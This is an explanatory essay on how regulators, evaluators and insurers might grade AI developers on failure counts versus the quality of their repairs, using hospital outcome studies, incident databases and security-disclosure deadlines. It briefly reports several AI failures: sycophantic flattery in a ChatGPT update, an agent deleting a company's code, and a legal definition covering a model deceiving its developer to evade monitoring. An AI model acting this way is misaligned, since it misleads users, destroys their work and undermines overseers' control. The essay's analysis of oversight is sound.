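# Grading AI Developers on How They Fix Failures

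## What counts as a failure and what counts as a fix

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and offer them to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems sometimes go wrong. A chatbot might flatter its users, or a coding assistant might delete files it should have left alone. Regulators, outside evaluators, insurers and others who oversee these companies need some way to tell which of them handle such problems well. They can look at a developer's failure count, which is the number of failures on its record over some period. They can also look at its remediation quality, which is how fast it fixed each problem, whether it found the cause, whether the problem came back, and whether it told the truth about what happened.

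Ranking developers by how many failures they have can give a different order from ranking them by how well they fix those failures. Suppose developer A recorded forty failures this year. It stopped most of them within hours, traced nearly all of them to a cause, and published what it found, and two recurred. Developer B recorded five. It took weeks to stop each one and explained none of them, and three recurred. An overseer would have to decide which developer to trust more.

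The answer depends on how much repair quality counts toward the grade, which the overseer could settle in three ways. Under replacement, the overseer ignores the failure count and grades only on repair quality, so A wins easily. Under weighing, the overseer grades on both, and the result depends on how many extra failures a good repair record can offset. Under a tie-break rule, the overseer ranks developers by failure count and considers repair quality only when the counts are similar. Forty and five aren't similar, so B wins and the overseer never considers its poor repairs.

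Each version depends on a different assumption about the count. Replacement makes sense only if the count is close to worthless as evidence. The tie-break rule requires a count good enough to sort developers before anyone has looked at a single repair. Weighing can work with a count that is partly informative, but somebody then has to decide how much weight the count gets relative to the repairs.

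### Failures, incidents and flaws

A failure is a case in which an AI system, or the process that builds or tests it, does something its developer meant to prevent. It need not hurt anyone. In an ordinary example from April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, telling the model to keep its messages short. The instruction made the model worse at programming, by 3% on one of the company's tests, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

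An incident is a failure that caused harm or nearly did. One example in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. If an engineer had caught the deletion just before it started, it would have been a near miss, which still counts as an incident.

A flaw is a standing weakness that can produce incidents, whether or not it has done so yet. For example, on 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The flaw existed from the day the change shipped, although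 a programmer who never took a long break would not have encountered it.

Not everyone defines these terms this way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. This excludes near misses that broke no policy but includes harmless policy violations. Wei and Heim, who do include near misses, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The definition matters to a grader because two developers with identical systems will report different numbers of incidents if only one logs near misses.

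### Why repairing a model is not like replacing a part

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the base model further on examples of ideal answers. Next, it has the model write its own answers, scores them with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model is an enormous set of numbers, and no single number holds the rule for, say, how polite to be. To offer the model to users, the developer runs it on its own computers, puts written instructions called a system prompt before each conversation, and usually adds filters around the model.

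A developer can fix a failure by changing the prompt, the filters and the other software around the model, often within hours. It can also change the model itself, which requires more training and another round of tests. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were all outside the model, and fixing them was fairly ordinary software work.

Faults in the model are harder to fix because the developer may not know what caused them or what else a fix will change. OpenAI faced both problems when its models began to mention goblins. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Training had applied that reward only when the personality was on,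 yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and the company had to add a written instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress it.

Checking a repair is also less certain than it is with a machine part. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the repair worked. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, and warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. It can also be hard to identify which system to repair. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its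 version, the user's location and the channel through which the user reached it, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the twelve reporting systems in their survey collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

### Four responses to one fault

A hypothetical chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose when a parent asks how much of a common painkiller to give a small child. One mother notices and writes to the developer, which can respond in four different ways.

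Containment is a step that stops the harm for now. For example, the developer adds a filter that catches questions about children's doses and sends the parent to a pharmacist, but the model is unchanged. Rolling back to an older version or shutting the chatbot down would also be containment.

Correcting the single case means fixing the instance that came to light. The developer writes to the mother with the correct dose, and perhaps searches its logs for other parents who got the wrong one.

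Corrective action removes the cause so the failure does not happen again. If engineers discover that a batch of training examples came from leaflets for adults but omitted the patient's age, they repair the examples, retrain the model, and test whether it now asks how old the child is.

Prevention removes the cause of a failure that hasn't happened yet. The engineers then check the examples about pregnancy and kidney disease, find the same kind of omission, and repair it before anyone receives a bad answer.

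This vocabulary comes from quality management. The international standard ISO 9000, as reproduced in FDA's *MDSAP QMS Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* (2024), defines a nonconformity as an unmet requirement and reserves "corrective action" for a step that removes the cause of a nonconformity to stop it from recurring. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), written by medical-device regulators and manufacturers, treats containment as a kind of correction that can happen before anyone knows the cause. For AI, it is useful to separate containment from correction, because the dosing filter protects parents who ask later but doesn't help a parent who already received the wrong number and may still be relying on it.

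Correcting the single case is sometimes enough. The FDA procedure gives the example of a clerk who miscopies something into a database, which is often a one-time oversight that needs no wider action. The Global Harmonization Task Force would also let a manufacturer stop at correction when the risk is small or the problem is unlikely to recur. The dosing answer would rarely meet either condition. Whatever in the model produced it is still there when the next parent asks, and many parents may be using the model.

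A grader cannot judge any of this by counting repairs. The Task Force warns manufacturers' managers that the number of improvement actions opened or closed is not enough to show whether the process works. A developer that adds forty filters could report forty closed items without having removed the cause of any failure.

### The dated line of a failure

Most questions about repair concern how much time passed between two events. Eight events in a failure's history are worth dating. Their order varies, since a developer may contain a fault before it knows the cause, or disclose one before it has a fix. The table shows these events for the Claude Code memory bug and for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger.

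| Point | What happens | ChatGPT sycophancy, 2025 | Claude Code memory bug, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The faulty change enters the system | In training, no public date; release began 24 April | 26 March |
| First occurs | The system first misbehaves | No public date | No public date |
| Detected | The developer learns of the fault | Clear by 27 April | No public date |
| Contained | A step stops the harm for now | New system prompt late on 27 April; rollback from 28 April | No separate step on record |
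| Cause found | The developer identifies what produced the fault | Early assessment, 2 May | No public date; the search took over a week |
| Fix released | A corrective action takes effect | Changes to testing promised, no dates | 10 April |
| Fix verified | A later test confirms that the fix works | No public date | No public date |
| Disclosed | The developer tells the public or an authority | First details that week; full account 2 May | 23 April |

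OpenAI looks fast on this line if the clock starts on 27 April, since it changed the system prompt that same night. But some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and trial users liked the update. If a grader judges that the testers' unease counts as detection, the clock starts before the launch. The grader also has to judge whether the rollback counts as a fix. It removed the faulty version, but OpenAI blamed the mix of reward signals and had no sycophancy test before launch. Going back to an older model could not change those parts of the process, so the rollback was containment and the corrective action was still to come.

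Time to fix is therefore ambiguous unless its start and end points are both specified. The memory bug was fixed 15 days after it was introduced. The time from detection to fix was shorter, but only Anthropic knows how long it was, because the company had been investigating complaints about Claude Code since early March, before this bug existed.

Such gaps are also normal in ordinary software. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked for dates in the histories of 3,758 security flaws with evidence of use by attackers. They could date the disclosure of 98% and found evidence of a patch for 15.7%. They could not find when the maker heard about or acknowledged any of the flaws.

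### Who could do the grading

A regulator can see what the law makes developers report. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such reporting as a one-way notice from a developer when an event crosses a set threshold, and recommends deadlines that don't assume the cause is known. It would leave near misses and lesser anomalies to voluntary channels. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so its preference for narrow thresholds is unsurprising, but such thresholds do leave gaps in what a regulator sees. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that in software every regulatory duty on vendors starts when a third party observes an attack, not when the vendor learns of a flaw. A regulator who relies on such reports sees incidents but misses most flaws, including those a developer fixed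 before they caused damage.

Independent evaluators can see only what the developer lets them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for access to information, systems and organizational processes, and says higher levels of assurance will probably require more, such as the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or permission to modify it. An evaluator with only the public product can try to reproduce an old failure, but would usually need internal access to learn whether the developer removed the cause or only filtered out the symptom.

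Published indices cover more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts worked largely from public material and a company survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The evidence window closed on 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, so any fix finished after that date could not count until the next edition.

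Customers see faults, sometimes before the developer does, but they rarely see the repair. Users complained about Claude Code while Anthropic still couldn't reproduce the problems through its own staff's use and tests. Anthropic's status-page notice *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) went from "investigating" to "resolved" in 22 minutes and gives no cause.

Wei and Heim point out that insurers could use incident data to price their policies. An insurer can also ask for repair records before covering a developer, which gives it leverage that a customer lacks. Its own claims files cover fewer faults, because a fault that the developer contained before anyone lost money leads to no claim.

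All of these graders depend to some degree on what the developer chooses to tell them, and the grade can affect that choice. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, partly because people stop volunteering reports to a body that may fine them for what they disclose.

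## What a count of failures can and cannot show

A developer's failure count depends partly on how safe its systems are. It also depends on how much people use them, how hard the developer looks for failures, and how many of the failures it finds go on the record. As a formula:

recorded failures = amount of use × true failure rate × share detected × share reported

The amount of use could be the number of conversations or the hours worked by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks such as editing files). The true failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, including those that nobody notices. The share detected is the fraction of those failures that the developer learns about. The share reported is the fraction of detected failures that the developer puts on the record. A grader usually wants to know the true failure rate but sees only the product of all four.

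Take two hypothetical developers, again called A and B, with the same amount of use. Both report everything they find.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the year | 100 million | 100 million |
| True failures per million conversations | 2 | 4 |
| True failures | 200 | 400 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share reported | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded failures | 160 | 80 |

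B looks twice as safe as A because it found half as many failures, but it actually had twice as many. A rule against concealment would not have helped, because neither developer hid anything, and dividing by use would not have helped, because use was equal. If B improved its monitoring until it also found 80% of its failures, its count would jump from 80 to 320 in the year it became more careful. Real companies' counts can rise this way too. Anthropic found a further incident only because it widened a search of its models' transcripts.

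A grader could estimate what share of its failures a company detects by having outside testers search independently. Suppose the testers confirm 50 failures in each company's systems. If A had already recorded 40 of its 50, it is probably detecting about 80% of its failures, and dividing its 160 recorded failures by 0.8 gives the true total of 200. If B had recorded only 10 of its 50, the same calculation gives 400. In practice, the estimated share would probably be too high, because testers tend to find the easy failures, which the developer is likely to have found too, rather than a fair sample.

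There is little public data on how many failures real developers miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer relying only on its monitors would have learned of those incidents late or never.

The formula also works only if everyone counts failures the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people. If a bug makes a coding agent delete files for a thousand customers, one developer could log a single incident and another could log a thousand. Legal definitions also differ. The EU AI Act counts a "serious incident" only when harm has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the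 most advanced models, also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

### Hospitals that looked harder recorded more

Medicine has good evidence of this distortion. In the United States, the rate at which surgical patients develop blood clots in their veins is a common measure of hospital quality. But a clot without obvious symptoms may go unrecorded unless a doctor orders a scan. Hospitals that scan more therefore find more clots and get worse scores, an effect called surveillance bias.

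*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in public data on 2,838 hospitals and in insurance claims for 954,926 surgical discharges. It sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rates, which are adjusted for patients' risk, rose with each step up in scanning.

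The hospitals that scanned more may have had sicker patients in ways the adjustment missed, but two findings suggest that this is probably not the whole explanation for their higher clot rates. First, Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on signs of quality such as size and accreditations. The top quarter gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Second, by a rough calculation from the study's averages, the hospitals that scanned least recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans, and those that scanned most recorded about 8. If the hospitals that scanned most only had more patients with clots, their scans should have found clots about as often as scans elsewhere. The lower rate suggests that they were scanning patients with fainter signs of a clot. Some of the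 difference in clot rates may still be real, but a patient who chose a hospital by this measure could easily have chosen a worse one.

The researchers could see how many scans each hospital had ordered, but a grader of AI developers usually has no comparable figure for how hard each developer searched. A failure count would be much easier to interpret if the developer also published how many transcripts it reviewed, how it chose them, and whether it changed its methods during the year.

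### Deaths after complications

Surveillance bias is a reason to distrust counts, but it doesn't show that the quality of a response is a better measure. To conclude that, a grader would want evidence that organizations with similar counts can differ a lot in how they respond to failures, and that the difference matters.

In a 2009 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick examined 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the study covered more than 150 hospitals, and those with high and low death rates performed similar mixes of procedures. The researchers divided the hospitals into five groups by risk-adjusted death rate, then compared how often patients had complications with how often they died after having one, which is known as "failure to rescue".

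| | Hospitals with the lowest death rates | Hospitals with the highest death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

A grader who counted all complications would have ranked the deadliest hospitals slightly ahead of the safest. Counting only major complications would have given the right order but made the gap look small. The hospitals differed far more in what happened to patients after a complication.

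About 39 of every 1,000 patients at the deadliest hospitals had a major complication and died, compared with about 20 at the safest. The table's figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the deadliest hospitals had matched the safest in only one respect. Matching their rate of major complications would have cut the 39 deaths to about 35, while matching their success at saving patients with major complications would have cut them to about 23.

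Later studies show that complications aren't always equally common across hospitals. The review *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* describes data on almost 120,000 older Americans who had heart or aortic surgery. The hospitals that performed the fewest operations had higher death rates after complications (known as failure to rescue). For two of the three operations, their odds of complications were also higher, by 12% and 18%. The number of operations a hospital performed was still more closely related to failure to rescue than to complications.

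*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) covers 41,506 Swiss patients with serious complications. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. Yet differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the total variation in who died. The rest came from the patients or from factors the researchers hadn't measured. The researchers could identify unusual hospitals only because they had so many cases, and they compared only the 61 hospitals with at least 100 cases each. A grader assessing an AI developer with five recorded failures has far less data.

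Measuring the response doesn't remove surveillance bias either. Schwappach and colleagues warn that small hospitals may miss or underreport complications, especially when a patient declines quickly and dies. A hospital that records only its most serious complications will seem worse at rescuing patients than one that also records many mild ones. Similarly, an AI developer that found hundreds of trivial faults and fixed them all in a day would have an excellent average repair time.

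The analogy between hospitals and AI developers has other limits. Doctors have fairly settled definitions of pneumonia and sepsis, and nobody disputes whether a patient has died, but graders don't agree on what an AI failure is or when its consequences are over. Complications also depend heavily on how ill the patients already were, which may be one reason complication rates vary so little between hospitals. A developer has more control over whether its product fails, so failure rates could vary more between developers. Saving one surgical patient also doesn't change the next patient's risk, whereas removing the cause of a model's failure protects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Good repairs should reduce later failures, so if a developer's true failure rate never falls, its repairs probably aren't as good as they look.

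The hospital studies show that the number of failures at a hospital doesn't always indicate how well it responds to them, and that the response can matter more than the number. Nobody has yet done a comparable study of AI developers.

### Public databases of AI incidents

A grader without access to a developer's own records might turn to a public database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI systems allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether to include it. The editors note that United States law requires the aviation industry to report accidents, but that AI had no such requirement when they began. They therefore built the collection from cases that had reached the popular or research press, and they advise readers to treat it as a record of "public incidents".

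The share detected and the share reported therefore depend heavily on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. The researchers caution that the press favors surprising or controversial stories, that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. A few active contributors can also affect the numbers. The database held seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues note that a small team of the database's editors had submitted many of the reports on police uses of AI.

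According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database's editors recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automatically searches news in many languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database's total for all of 2025. The two projects define incidents differently, but much of the gap must come from how widely they search.

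It's hard to tell how much of the 55% rise in the database is real. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that it partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which the share of businesses that had experienced any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among the businesses that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So there was probably some real increase, but the rise in the database doesn't measure how much the danger grew.

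The databases also lack a denominator, because they list incidents but not how much people used each system. Suppose one company has 500 million users and 50 incidents, and another has 5 million users and 5 incidents. The larger company has ten times as many incidents but one tenth as many per user. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues name this as a basic limit of incident reporting, since reports can't show how large a risk is without figures such as how widely a model is deployed or how often users make a certain kind of request. Even the number of users may be the wrong denominator. For accidental file deletion, the right one would be the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files, which normally only the developer knows.

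Some incidents are missing from every developer's count because nobody knows whose model was involved. In 9.4% of the cases that Richards and colleagues studied, nobody had identified the system's developer or deployer. About 80% of these cases involved deepfakes, which are faked images, video or audio of real people.

A grader can't use the database to judge repairs instead. Its editors have tried to collect developers' official responses to incidents, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports as responses. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. All five expressed an intention to improve, but none gave details of what the company had learned or would do differently.

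MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, so it has the same gaps as the database and is not an independent second source. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that some sampling bias is inevitable with voluntary reports. The tracker does add severity ratings, which a raw count lacks. To check them, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two experts rate ten incidents independently. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion. But if two experts reading the same reports agree so little, a ranking based on fine differences in severity will depend on who did the rating.

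### When a count is the better measure

Counts are still useful because they are harder for a developer to explain away. A developer can argue at length that its investigation was thorough and its fix was sound, and a grader often has to rely on documents the developer wrote. Gailmard and colleagues similarly argue that, in regulation, a company has less discretion when it reports an actual event than when it periodically assesses its own risks.

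A count also includes failures whose harm no later fix can undo, such as the loss of a customer's only copy of her work. A developer that repaired every failure well but kept having new ones would still be hurting people, and a grade based on repair alone would not reflect that harm. Even the raw count helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors, because a widely used product with a low failure rate can do more total harm than a little-used one with a high rate, though a customer choosing between the two should care about the rate.

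Counting failures works best for severe events that are hard to hide. When a car under automated control hits a parked fire truck, the police, the injured and the press will usually know about it. Nearly all such events are therefore detected and reported, and dividing their count by the amount of use gives roughly the true failure rate. Reporting rules can help keep the count this complete. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, high-severity events, and cite the US rule requiring developers of automated driving systems to report accidents within a day.

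Suppose 5% of the true failures at Developers A and B are severe, and every severe failure becomes public. A's record of 160 failures then includes 10 severe ones and 150 milder ones, while B's record of 80 includes 20 severe ones and 60 milder ones. The total count makes B look safer, but the count of severe failures correctly shows that B is half as safe as A.

Here the grader needed only one line between severe and mild failures. A line based on plain facts, such as a death, an injury or a financial loss above a set amount, should produce less disagreement than the ratings in MIT's pilot. But it leaves out harms that are hard to measure, such as a chatbot slowly worsening a user's delusions.

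Small numbers are a harder problem because chance can produce large differences between equally safe developers. If two such developers had 30 severe incidents between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. With only five incidents, a split of four to one or worse would happen three times in eight. Differences in rank based on numbers that small would often be due to luck.

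A count corrected for use and severity is therefore the better measure when the events are serious enough to become public whatever the developer does, when the grader has a reasonable estimate of how much the system is used, and when there are enough events to compare. Car crashes can meet all three conditions. Most failures of chatbots and coding agents don't, because they are mild or because only the developer's own logs reveal them. For those failures, a low count could mean that the system is safe or that the developer missed failures, and a grader would learn more from how the developer handled the ones it found.

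If no developer's AI has yet caused a particular kind of catastrophe, every developer's count for it is zero, so the count can't rank them. The obvious substitute is to count near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI, although other high-risk industries track them routinely.

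## How long a fix takes

A developer can usually make a repair look fast by choosing which two of the many possible dates to measure between, so speed is harder to grade than it looks. Software security is a useful precedent because researchers and governments have set deadlines for repairs there, and some of them publish the dates.

### How researchers disclose a security flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made photo can take over a phone. If she publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw before anyone has fixed it. If she tells only the company that wrote the faulty code, the company may put off fixing it for years. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise. She reports the flaw to the company privately and sets a deadline for publishing it. The company confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch (a code change that fixes the flaw), and releases it. Phone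 makers that use the code build the patch into their own updates, which phone owners then install. The researcher publishes the technical details some time after the patch comes out, or at the deadline if there is no patch.

Suppose the faulty code first shipped on 1 January, and the researcher reported the flaw on 1 June. The company released a patch on 10 July, the phone maker sent out an update on 1 September, and one owner installed it on 15 September. There are at least four ways to measure how long this repair took.

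| Start | Stop | Days | What makes the time short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher reports the flaw, 1 June | Company releases a patch, 10 July | 39 | The company writes patches quickly |
| Company releases a patch, 10 July | Phone maker sends out an update, 1 September | 53 | The phone maker adopts patches quickly |
| Phone maker sends out an update, 1 September | Owner installs it, 15 September | 14 | Updates are easy to install |
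| Faulty code ships, 1 January | Owner installs the update, 15 September | 257 | All of the above, and somebody finds the flaw early |

The company could truthfully report a fix time of 39 days, although an attacker could have used a photo to take over the owner's phone for 257 days. The 39-day clock is still a fair measure of how fast the company works once it knows about a flaw, because other people control much of the remaining time. But a company graded on that clock gets no credit for finding flaws before they ship or for helping the phone maker adopt the patch. Grading on the 257-day clock, which covers the whole period of danger, rewards both but also penalizes the company for other people's delays.

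A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, so the two middle clocks measure almost no time. They matter when people download a model and run it themselves, because each copy keeps the fault until its owner replaces it.

### What the deadlines time

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its *90+30 policy* gives a software maker 90 days from the team's private report of a flaw to release a patch. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though it may grant up to 14 extra days to a maker that expects to finish within them. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90.

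In July 2025 the team also began to announce each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, wanted to warn companies further down the chain, such as the phone maker in the example, that they would soon need a patch. The change also helps anyone grading the maker, because someone other than the maker sets the start date and publishes it before anyone knows how the repair will turn out.

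However, Project Zero, which records these times, is part of Google and has interests of its own. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. He thought Project Zero's credibility depended on holding Google to the same standard. Project Zero's published table does include Google's failures. On 3 November 2026, it showed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's Pixel phones and Android software.

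The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with flaws in the software they use. It also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In June 2026 CISA replaced its earlier rules with a directive that sets deadlines of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadline depends on whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attack would give. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

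For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already got in. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that patching a flaw rarely removes an intruder who has already used it. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case. It isn't clear how strictly CISA will enforce them. According to SecurityWeek, the previous directive did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines.

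Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has set deadlines for a third activity, reporting. It covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include devices and software. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the EU's cybersecurity agency opened the online platform for these reports on the day the duties began. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses.

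These reporting duties set no deadline for the fix. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so a manufacturer with no fix has no deadline for that report. A company could meet every reporting deadline while its customers waited months for a patch. A grader could use the European deadlines to judge how quickly an AI developer warns people, but would need a separate standard for how quickly it fixes the problem.

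### Do deadlines make fixes faster?

Project Zero's own figures suggest that its deadline helped. According to Willis (2020), some flaws took more than six months to fix around the time the team started in 2014, while in 2019 makers fixed 97.7% of the reported flaws within the deadline. The evidence is limited because it compares the slowest cases of one period with the overall rate in another. There was also no comparison group of makers without a deadline, so we can't tell how much fixes would have sped up anyway.

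A change in 2020 came closer to a test. Until then, Project Zero could publish the details of a flaw as soon as the maker had fixed it. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default, so a maker that released a patch on day 20 gave its users 70 days to install it before the details came out. The team expected makers to work faster to gain that time. A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long patches took. Makers may have responded to the deadline, but they don't seem to have cared much about gaining extra time for users by beating it. Project Zero then adopted the present 90+30 rule and thought it could probably cut the 90 days to 84 in 2022, but the limit is still 90.

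Recent results are worse than the 97.7% of 2019. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the flaws the team reported in 2026. By 3 November, 46 of them were at least 90 days old. Makers had closed 37 of those within 90 days and three more within the next 14 days, so only 87% were closed even with the extra time. The other six were overdue, and most of them were Google's. These numbers are small, and "closed" includes cases where the maker decided no fix was necessary. Still, a public deadline doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the people who set it work for the company that has to meet it.

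Deadlines may also make patches worse. Willis complained in 2020 that makers were too often "papering over the cracks", blocking the reported attack without fixing its cause or looking for similar flaws. He acknowledged that Project Zero's emphasis on speed might add to the problem, and one reason for withholding details until day 90 was to give makers time to fix flaws thoroughly. He gave no figures on how often hurried patches fail. If they fail often, a grader who rewards only speed will favor superficial repairs, so the grade also has to count whether failures recur.

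However, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on systems that haven't installed it. A maker that takes longer over a patch may produce a better one, but users then have less time to install it safely once it is released.

### Why average repair times mislead

Suppose a developer fixes nine faults in one day each, and a tenth takes 91 days. Its average repair time is 10 days, although none of the repairs took about that long. If it works the same way next year but has no difficult faults, its average will fall to one day, and it could claim to have made repairs 90% faster.

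Repair times often include many short ones and a few very long ones. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* studies this problem in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. The underlying records, shown in slides on the website of USENIX, a computing association, cover 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents at three companies. Davidovič used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws repeated random samples to show how much a result varies by chance, and concluded that mean time to recovery and similar averages are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends.

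Suppose a developer has twenty failures every year, and the standard deviation of its repair times equals their mean. Even if its repair work never gets better or worse, its yearly average will change by more than 30% by chance about one year in three. Two AI developers whose averages differ by that much could easily be equally fast.

Release schedules also distort the times. Project Zero's table includes eight flaws that the team reported to Apple between 25 August and 10 September 2026. All eight closed on 26 October, so their repair times range from 46 to 62 days. Apple probably released the fixes together, in which case the differences reflect only when the team reported each flaw.

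An average of completed repair times leaves out the flaws nobody has fixed. Suppose a developer has ten flaws to fix, all discovered on the same day. It fixes four of them, in 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, and the other six are still open on day 100. The mean repair time is 12.5 days, which looks excellent but covers only four of the ten flaws. The median for all ten must be more than 100 days, because it is halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest repair times, and both of those repairs are still unfinished.

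The mean can even get worse when the developer fixes an old flaw. If the developer fixes a fifth flaw on day 110, the mean rises from 12.5 days to 32. A developer that cared only about this number would leave its oldest flaws unfixed.

The same thing happens in real data. By 3 November 2026, makers had closed 57 of the 107 flaws in Project Zero's table, in a median of 42 days. Many of the other 50 were only days or weeks old, so counting them all as slow would be unfair. A better method is to look only at the 46 flaws that were at least 90 days old and rank the six still open as the slowest, which gives a median of about 70 days.

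Even that number covers only the time until the maker marked a flaw as fixed. Project Zero could tell when a fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 closed flaws.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An average repair time for the fixed entries would describe about 4% of these flaws, and probably the easier ones. It also wouldn't measure Anthropic's speed, because the maintainers make the repairs. The ledger is better evidence of Anthropic's ability to find flaws than of how it handles failures in its own models.

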